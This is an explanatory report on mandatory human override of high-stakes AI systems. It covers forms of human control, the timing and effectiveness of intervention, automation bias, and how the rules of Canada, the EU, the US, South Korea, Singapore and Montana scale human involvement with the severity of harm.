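# Mandatory human override and matching human control to the severity of harm in high-stakes AI systems

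## What human override is and what it needs to work

Human override is a person's act of rejecting, changing, reversing or stopping what an automated system proposes or does. Many laws, engineering standards and policy proposals require some capacity for override in systems that could cause serious harm, and many of them require more as the possible harm grows. Two examples from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues show how different the act can be. In one, a factory robot is about to injure a worker, and the person supervising it presses the stop button. In the other, an AI tool assesses university applications and makes recommendations. A member of the admissions committee thinks an assessment is wrong, disregards it and reports the fault to the tool's provider. The robot's supervisor has a second or two at best to act, while the committee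 may well have days.

Override is a single act within the broader job of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a stop button that nobody can reach in time does not make oversight more effective.

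### Four forms of control

A rule that calls for "human control" can mean any of four arrangements. Under prior approval, which many writers call human in the loop, the system may not act until a person agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process produces no output without the person's contribution. Under supervised operation, or human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, because the person can divert the process but isn't needed for it to run.

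In practice, if the person does nothing, the action doesn't happen under prior approval but goes ahead under supervised operation. A veto window, in which the system announces an action and carries it out after thirty seconds unless someone objects, is therefore a form of supervised operation, though it may look like approval on the screen.

Prior approval is the stronger form in principle, but it can weaken with use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to build AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), describes how users who face too many prompts click approve by reflex ("approval fatigue"), while too few prompts let irreversible damage through. It recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person. Part of the decision then depends on how actions are sorted,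 and a dangerous action mislabelled as low-risk goes ahead without human review.

A stop control halts the system and returns the task to manual operation. It works best where the system has a safe state, a condition that it can enter without human help and that prevents or limits harm. A factory robot can stand still, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so switching off its automation means a takeover, in which control passes to a person while the task is under way. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop that brings a costly interruption and a slow restart, and let the process run instead. It proposes a separate control that pauses the automation briefly and then lets it resume.

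Reversal afterwards leaves the action in place until someone reviews and undoes it, often after a complaint. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed examination after contestation alongside approval, monitoring and the stop button. Periodic review is easy to confuse with reversal, but it does not necessarily undo anything. Tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system, as in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), can give feedback on its answers, but the students have already read them. Baum and Laux distinguish override from reversal by whether the output has taken effect, so ordinary override is still possible while a person checks a batch of decisions before release, however long the check takes.

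Some actions cannot be reversed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases as examples. It concludes that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when its irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Severity, reversibility and the proportionality principle

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how probable it is. Risk in the usual engineering sense combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. An error that costs €100 and occurs once in a hundred decisions has an expected cost of €1 per decision, the same as an error that costs €1 million and occurs once in a million decisions. A rule that scales human control with severity still requires much stricter control for the million-euro error. One defence of such a rule is that nobody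 can estimate one-in-a-million frequencies with much confidence.

Actions also vary in how reversible they are. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, sorts an agent's actions into those with no external effect, those that are automatically reversible, those that are reversible only with effort or compensation, and those that are irreversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) states that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it. For example, money sent by bank transfer is no easier to recover if a manager approved the transfer.

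Rules use such properties to sort systems or decisions into risk tiers by their potential harm, and each tier determines which controls are necessary. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, an agent that books irreversible external payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. In *R-BED*, one reason to place a high-consequence system in the strictest tier is that harm might set in before people detect a failure.

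The tiers are based on the proportionality principle, which holds that human control should increase with the severity of the possible harm. The oversight article of the EU's AI Act contains a version of this principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes one, recommending that human decision points for AI agents match the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. It would let approval requirements relax as an agent demonstrates reliability.

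Advocates' practical reason for human override is that it helps correct errors. People can catch inaccurate or discriminatory outputs and, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put it in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, serve as a fallback when an AI system fails. They also make an ethical case, that oversight ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. The point about judgement comes close to an argument from dignity, that someone who stands to lose a university place or their liberty deserves consideration by a person who can grasp what the loss means, even if a machine's score would be just as accurate.

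These reasons are independent of each other. Whether human review corrects errors is an empirical question, and if reviewers in some setting make outcomes worse, that is an argument against human control there. The argument from dignity could survive that finding in university admissions, but it has little bearing on a robot arm. Accountability depends on what the person can do. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice. The study concerns how responsible people feel rather than how responsible they are, but it gives a reason to doubt that naming someone as the overseer secures accountability.

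The principle is harder to apply to grave harms that can happen too quickly for a person to prevent them. The May 2026 version of Singapore's governance framework for AI agents includes case studies that take this into account. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), they sort actions into tiers by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, and bar the agent from taking any in the highest tier.

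### The steps of an override and the time they take

To override a system, a person must notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to intervene, and act. The action must then take effect. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses head scans for bleeding. A radiologist spots a false finding, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The override takes effect only if the corrected report reaches the treating doctors before they act on the original.

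Required time is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. Available time runs from the first sign that intervention is needed to the moment it is too late. That moment comes before the harm itself, because brakes and valves take time to work. If the first sign appears at time *s*, the harm would occur at time *h*, and the intervention needs a time *e* to take effect, then

available time = *h* − *s* − *e*

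and the override can prevent the harm only if the required time is no longer than this. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot arm would strike a worker two seconds after it first visibly leaves its path, and that it needs half a second to come to rest. The supervisor has one and a half seconds. Averages mislead here. If the median supervisor needs exactly one and a half seconds, about half of the attempts fail.

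When a system needs prior approval, it waits for a person before acting, so a slow reviewer causes delay. For a patient with a brain bleed, that delay may itself be harmful. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that agents continue with the parts of a task that do not depend on the action awaiting approval, so that organisations have less reason to cut back oversight to save time.

A large number of cases can leave reviewers little time for each decision, even when none is urgent. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which leaves less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored what reviewers need from an interface, so they do not establish how many grading errors people catch at that pace. An admissions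 committee with a week to review several thousand applications would also have little time for each one.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that the right response to a failure in an industrial plant depends on how quickly the failure develops. If operators can leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. With less time, they may be able to "buy time" with responses they have overlearned through frequent practice on a realistic simulator. A failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, the plant should not be built.

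When a system acts too fast for a person to intervene, some human control is still possible in advance. Baum and Laux note that nobody can correct a car's automatic emergency braking as it happens, but a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand.

### What the person needs besides time

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. One is causal power, which means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button is broken or if the workplace ignores their objections by default. Another is epistemic access, which means that the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what may go wrong and which intervention would help.

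Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can the job, if watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist overseer of an admissions system who deliberately overwrites high rankings of people of colour. Such a person may still have all the power, knowledge and self-control the role needs.

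Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their account rests on conceptual analysis, and they ran no experiment to test it. They deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because contexts differ, so a legislator who wants a threshold will have to find it elsewhere.

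The conditions are more useful for locating failures. Time pressure can undermine epistemic access, when a person has only a few seconds to understand a warning and react, and causal power, when the option to override expires before the person can use it. A duty to justify decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but it may also deter overrides if the person must file a report after each one and doubts that the explanation will be accepted. Given such uncertainties, *R-BED* recommends that evaluators credit human oversight only after measuring it under a realistic workload with deliberately planted errors, and count it as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action.

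Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or its silence, over other available evidence, threatens epistemic access in particular. For example, a doctor might accept a false finding that the scan plainly contradicts, or an operator might dismiss a strange noise because no alarm has sounded. Good systems make the bias worse because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is nearly always right, and a long period without bad consequences can make people careless. One possible remedy is to withhold the system's output until the reviewer has formed a view, but only slower cases leave enough time for this.

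People who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, also make false overrides, meaning they override correct outputs. The detection rate, which is the share of the system's errors that a person overrides, is therefore a poor measure on its own, because someone who rejects every output has a detection rate of 100%.

### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's argument

Engineers studied these questions long before current AI systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and introduced an influential ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then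 acts. On the scale, this is one more step, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind, because the computer no longer needs approval and the human has to intervene to stop it.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated at one stage and leave another to people. For example, software can analyse a scan and a doctor can choose the treatment. Sheridan said that same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

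Levels of automation describe who does what at a given moment, but Bainbridge was concerned with how automation affects the operator over time. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again when they have to take over. They usually have to do so when something is already wrong and the work requires more skill than average. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information.

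Bainbridge thought monitoring, in its basic form, was humanly impossible. She cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, also published in 1983, described a growing number of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do.

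Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument, mainly about process plants, that relies on other people's studies. She expected operators to keep a substantial role and did not argue for removing them. She suggested that they take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator. Operators who handle frequent alarms get much of their practice during normal work, so she suggested that training may need the greatest investment in plants that almost never need the operator to step in.

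## Laws and directives that scale human involvement with impact

Legislators who want human control to increase with potential harm need a way to classify AI systems. Canada's federal government scores them with a questionnaire, the European Union lists uses and products in a regulation, and Singapore's framework for AI agents classifies individual actions. The method determines which systems may make decisions without a person, and each method misclassifies some systems.

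### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, is a binding policy for federal departments rather than a statute. It covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit applications and authorising a drug for sale. About 97 institutions fall under the directive, but the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems do not.

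The directive also applies when software only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer decides, so a department cannot avoid it by having a person sign off at the end. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because that software does not replace anyone's judgement.

The department must complete and publish an assessment before a system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 risk questions in six areas, and the answers add up to a raw impact score.

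| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions concern mitigation, including consultation, data quality, audit trails, recourse and privacy. They are worth up to 77 points. If *R* is the raw impact score and *M* is the mitigation score, the current score *S* is

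*S* = *R* when *M* is less than 80% of 77

*S* = 0.85 × *R* when *M* is at least 80% of 77

Dividing *S* by 169 gives the system's percentage, which determines its level. The human involvement requirements in the table below are from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Percentage | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | Reversible and brief | No direct involvement required |
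| II | 26–50 | Likely reversible and short-term | No direct involvement required |
| III | 51–75 | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Intervention points during the process, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100 | Irreversible and perpetual | As at Level III |

The directive has four levels but only two degrees of human involvement. Levels III and IV both require prior approval, because a person must make each decision. Level IV mostly adds scrutiny before launch. The department must consult at least two outside experts instead of one, and approval for the system must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, rather than from the department's deputy head.

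### How mitigation can remove the human decision

Suppose a department builds a tool to assess benefit applications and its raw impact score is 90. That is 53% of 169, so the tool is at Level III and an officer must make every final decision. Now suppose the department also scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, which is just over 80%. The tool's score falls by 15% to 76.5, or 45% of 169. It is now at Level II and may decide applications without direct human involvement, although a wrong refusal would harm an applicant as much as before.

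By the same calculation, the deduction removes the requirement for a person to make the final decision in any system with a raw score from 87 to 99. Systems with raw scores from 129 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III, which changes who approves them, but a person must still make the final decision.

The deduction is reasonable as a measure of risk, in the usual sense of likelihood combined with severity, because better data make errors less likely and an effective appeal process makes them easier to reverse. But it lets good documentation and consultation substitute for a human decision, in a rule meant to keep people in charge of the gravest decisions. The deduction is also all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full 15%, so a team just below the threshold has a strong reason to find one more point.

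Severity also has limited weight in the raw score. The impact questions account for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with maximum scores for impact and decision type would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need at least 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Such a system would probably get many of those points, because it is likely to use personal data and affect vulnerable people. But the scoring does not guarantee that an irreversible decision is placed at the level whose description mentions irreversibility.

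Uncertainty can also lower the level. Under the tool's instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. The Government of Canada partly compensates by having departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, when they should know more.

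### The 2025 amendment

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records an amendment to the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the change mentions greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, but not human involvement.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from November, kept the final human decision at Levels III and IV and added that people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. Departments would also have to document overrides and use them to identify problems. The draft is not the adopted text, but the assessment tool's page, dated 28 May 2026, still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements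 that increase with the level. The final-decision rule has therefore probably survived, though these documents do not confirm its current wording.

The draft also rewrote the descriptions of the four levels, which the 2023 text bases on the size, duration and reversibility of a decision's effects. The draft added the clients' circumstances, the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data. These additions bring the descriptions closer to what the questionnaire measures, but make severity one consideration among several.

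### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act sorts AI uses into categories rather than scoring them. It prohibits some uses, classes others as high-risk, imposes transparency duties on a further group and places few obligations on the rest. It requires human oversight for the high-risk class.

Under Article 6, a system can enter that class in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment, as some medical devices and machines do. It can also serve a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A tool that ranks job applicants is on the list regardless of how many people the employer hires.

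A list is more predictable than a score, and a provider can't get off it by earning mitigation points. But it is a crude measure of severity. Software that makes large, irreversible payments between companies isn't covered by Annex III just because the sums are large, while a listed use may have fairly low stakes.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This creates an incentive to present a system as a mere aid to a human decision-maker. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, and Bauer, a compliance consultant,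 still described the guidelines as a draft in September.

### What Article 14 requires

As it stood on 27 July 2026, the oversight article on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

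The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which could matter where an abrupt stop is itself dangerous, for instance in software that controls a patient's ventilator.

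Unlike Canada's directive, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make the final decision. The provider of a recruitment tool might have a recruiter confirm each rejection, or let the tool reject applicants while the recruiter watches and can intervene. The article's wording alone doesn't settle which is sufficient. With some exceptions, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

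Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The benefit of a second check depends on how similar the checkers' mistakes are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but the figure could stay close to 20% if they tend to be wrong about the same matches.

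The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the Act's most specific human check from some of the most serious cases it covers. There may be practical reasons for the exception, such as a border post having only one qualified officer on duty, but it reverses the expected relation, in which human control increases with the severity of harm.

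Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for daily oversight. As Bauer summarises it, the deployer must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Bauer's main criticism is that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but a regulator can observe only procedure. Records can show that a company appointed an overseer and sent her on a course, but not that she would notice a bad output.

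Nobody can yet judge these articles by their enforcement. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting EN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission accepts the finished standard as a harmonised one, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Article 14 contains no numerical requirement, but one could enter the EU regime through such a standard.

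### Rules in the United States, South Korea and Singapore

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For such AI, agencies must provide suitable human oversight and intervention, a way for people to appeal and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits significant harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in particular cases.

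California's regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Canada requires a person to make grave decisions, whereas California can free a business from duties because a person makes them, so whether the California regulations apply depends largely on who counts as a real reviewer.

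Colorado's rules on human review also start in January 2027. The state's original 2024 act provided for appeals against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It defines high-impact AI mainly by sector, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening, and requires operators to provide for human management and supervision. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents classifies actions rather than sectors, so an agent may carry out one action freely and need approval for another.

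| Rule | What determines the tier | Control in the strictest tier that permits use |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A score for the whole system | A person makes the final decision |
| EU AI Act | The product or use | People can monitor, override and stop the system; two people confirm biometric matches, with exceptions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The effect of the decision or action | Suitable oversight, intervention and appeal |
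| California's regulations | The type of decision and the absence of a qualifying reviewer | Notice, opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mainly the sector | Human management and supervision |
| Singapore's framework for agents | The individual action | Human approval |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a required detection rate. Sorting by action suits AI agents best, because a single agent can both draft a harmless memo and delete a live database. But it requires someone to classify every action in advance, whereas a score or a list of uses needs only one classification per system, which an authority can check more easily.

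### An academic scheme for matching control to risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a more direct link between risk and the form of control. They first identify what a system will do and whom it may affect, then assess its risk, and finally assign a form of oversight. Low-risk systems operate under supervision, while medium- and high-risk systems have a human in the loop who guides or corrects outputs as they arise. A third form, human in command, gives people ultimate authority over the system and its objectives, especially in sensitive or critical situations.

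In their clinical trial examples of the scheme, software may process reports of non-serious side effects and pass those it can't handle to a person. When it screens possible participants, a researcher confirms its selections. When it predicts safety risks to patients, which is their example of human in command, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. The last two arrangements are hard to tell apart, since in both a researcher reviews each result before anyone acts on it.

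A more serious difficulty is that the scheme gives riskier systems a slower form of control. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review may delay urgent decisions, as in a medical emergency, and answer that oversight should be proportionate to the risk and impact. That does not resolve cases where the impact is high and time is short. They illustrate the scheme with examples from the literature but do not test whether reviewers catch more errors under it.

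### Green's objection

All these rules rest on the assumption that people can do the oversight they are assigned. In a 2022 study, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argued from existing research that the assumption is mostly wrong because people are unable to perform the oversight functions the policies require.

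His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, the policy gives a false sense of security. Such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms", in the words that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote. An agency can point to the official who reviews the algorithm's output, and the vendor can say that its product only advises. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame.

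The first claim is empirical, and its strength depends on how well results from particular tasks and reviewers generalize to others. The second could hold even if reviewers were moderately good. If they caught half of an algorithm's errors, an agency might still use their presence to avoid asking whether it should have bought the algorithm. Green objects to using reviewers to justify adoption. A defender of oversight could reply that an algorithm without a reviewer is worse for the person it wrongs, which is true in many cases but doesn't address Green's objection.

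Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it relies on. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. This moves much of the human control to before the system runs, when people have months to decide. It can't correct individual errors later, so it complements case-by-case review but can't fully replace it.

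### The EDPS's list of false assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve flawed assumptions and gives an example for each.

Rules that rely on people to handle exceptions make two assumptions about the technology. They assume that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. But a system may be unable to recognise the limits of its abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case on. Such rules can therefore fail before a person becomes involved.

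Seven assumptions concern the relation between people and systems. Organisations assume that automation doesn't affect human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, and that operators have both the authority and the technical means to override the system. They also expect that people and machines together will do better than either alone, that explanations will improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.

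The Polish employment service's profiling of job seekers between 2014 and 2019 shows how several of these can fail together. Software sorted people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, so humans nominally made the final decision, much as at Levels III and IV in Canada. But the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the software. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

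The remaining three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions, the last of which the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues. Its example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debt notices based on automated income matching from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. The targets were enough to undermine review without the ill will of the racist overseer in Sterz and colleagues' example.

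The EDPS gives one example per assumption, which is enough to show that the assumption can fail but not how often it does. Some examples also fit their assumptions only loosely. To illustrate the assumption that operators have authority, the EDPS describes the algorithm that adjusted British school grades in 2020, where an external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The problem there was a failure of institutional control rather than an operator's fear of overriding the system.

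The EDPS treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and sets conditions for it, including enough time for review. It notes that the time needed varies with the judgement. Checking that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. This is a good argument against a single statutory minimum review time for all decisions, but it doesn't rule out minimum times for particular tasks.

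### Testing oversight before deployment

Both Green and the EDPS want evidence that oversight works in the setting where an organisation will rely on it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of the earlier paper into measures that EU institutions can apply to themselves. The institutions can track the error detection rate, the frequency of overrides and the average reaction time. They can also plant simulated anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the test does not harm operators' performance or affect anyone's case.

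For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist includes independent review by more than one person and a procedure for resolving disagreements. Operators would have a maximum workload per shift and the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. The workload limit is the closest thing in the checklist to a minimum review time. With a limit of 240 cases per eight-hour shift, for example, an operator who works the full shift would average at least two minutes per case. But the checklist doesn't set a specific limit, and completing it is a voluntary self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance.

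The Dutch data protection authority's guidance similarly calls for appropriate timing, manageable workloads and monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a rate of 1% might mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its outputs.

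Planted errors resolve this ambiguity because the tester knows which outputs are wrong, and they make testing feasible when real errors are rare. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 90% of errors could get it from 29 independent planted errors if the reviewers caught them all. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 90% would do that only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A single miss would require a longer test. If the system errs once in a thousand cases, 29 real errors would take about 29,000 cases to appear, and someone would still have to find the ones the reviewers missed.

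Such a test would also have to include correct outputs and count how often reviewers wrongly override them. The workload should be realistic, as *R-BED* recommends, and the planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more alert. A result from before launch may not last, because people grow used to a reliable system and the system changes. The EDPS therefore recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated.

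A detection rate that is acceptable for one system may be far too low for another. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 benefit applications a year and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 100 people still lose money they were entitled to. Halving the software's error rate would spare 50 of them with no extra work for the reviewers. Under the EDPS's checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks.

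## Rules for infrastructure, frontier models and weapons

A failure at a power plant or in a missile battery can kill many people, which no later appeal can undo. If human control should increase with the severity of harm, the law should require the most control in these settings. In 2025 Montana's legislature considered such a rule for infrastructure, but removed its main requirement before passing it.

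### What Montana enacted

The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), introduced as SB 212, required deployers to preserve human override wherever an AI system wholly or partly controlled critical infrastructure. The deployer had to be able to disable the system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It also had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and to test a risk management policy with a fallback for running the facility without the AI.

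The text that the Montana Legislature passed has none of these duties. It only requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and it sets no deadline. In developing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The state's code has the same wording, published in the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) noted at the time that an amendment had removed the shutdown requirement.

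Many accounts still describe the law as a shutdown mandate, perhaps partly because of the official copy of the final bill. Its last page gives the title as "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy", apparently because the deleted words lost their strikethrough.

The amendments also narrowed the duty from any AI system that controlled a facility to only those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act doesn't define this term. Other US laws use it for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so an operator could argue that software which opens and closes valves makes no consequential decisions.

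Montana's act mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, and it allows the government to restrict that right only where necessary for a compelling public interest. The introduced version listed the ability to shut down an infrastructure AI and return to human control as one such interest. The enacted version also replaces this item with having a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city could still defend a shutdown requirement in court, but it could not cite the statute for support.

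Even the bill's original duty did not specify how long regaining control could take or tie that time to how soon harm could occur. A reasonable time might be several hours at a water treatment plant with full reservoirs, but a fault on a power grid can spread within seconds.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of the US Congress proposed several shutdown rules in 2026, which differ mainly in who can stop the system. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. The details below come from the 13 July draft that Lieu posted.

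The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds measure size and commercial success, which are only rough proxies for the severity of possible harm. They would exclude a model that runs a chemical plant if its development fell below the $100 million threshold, but include a larger, high-earning model that mostly drafts emails.

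Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers. The human override would therefore need the department to give the order and the company to carry it out.

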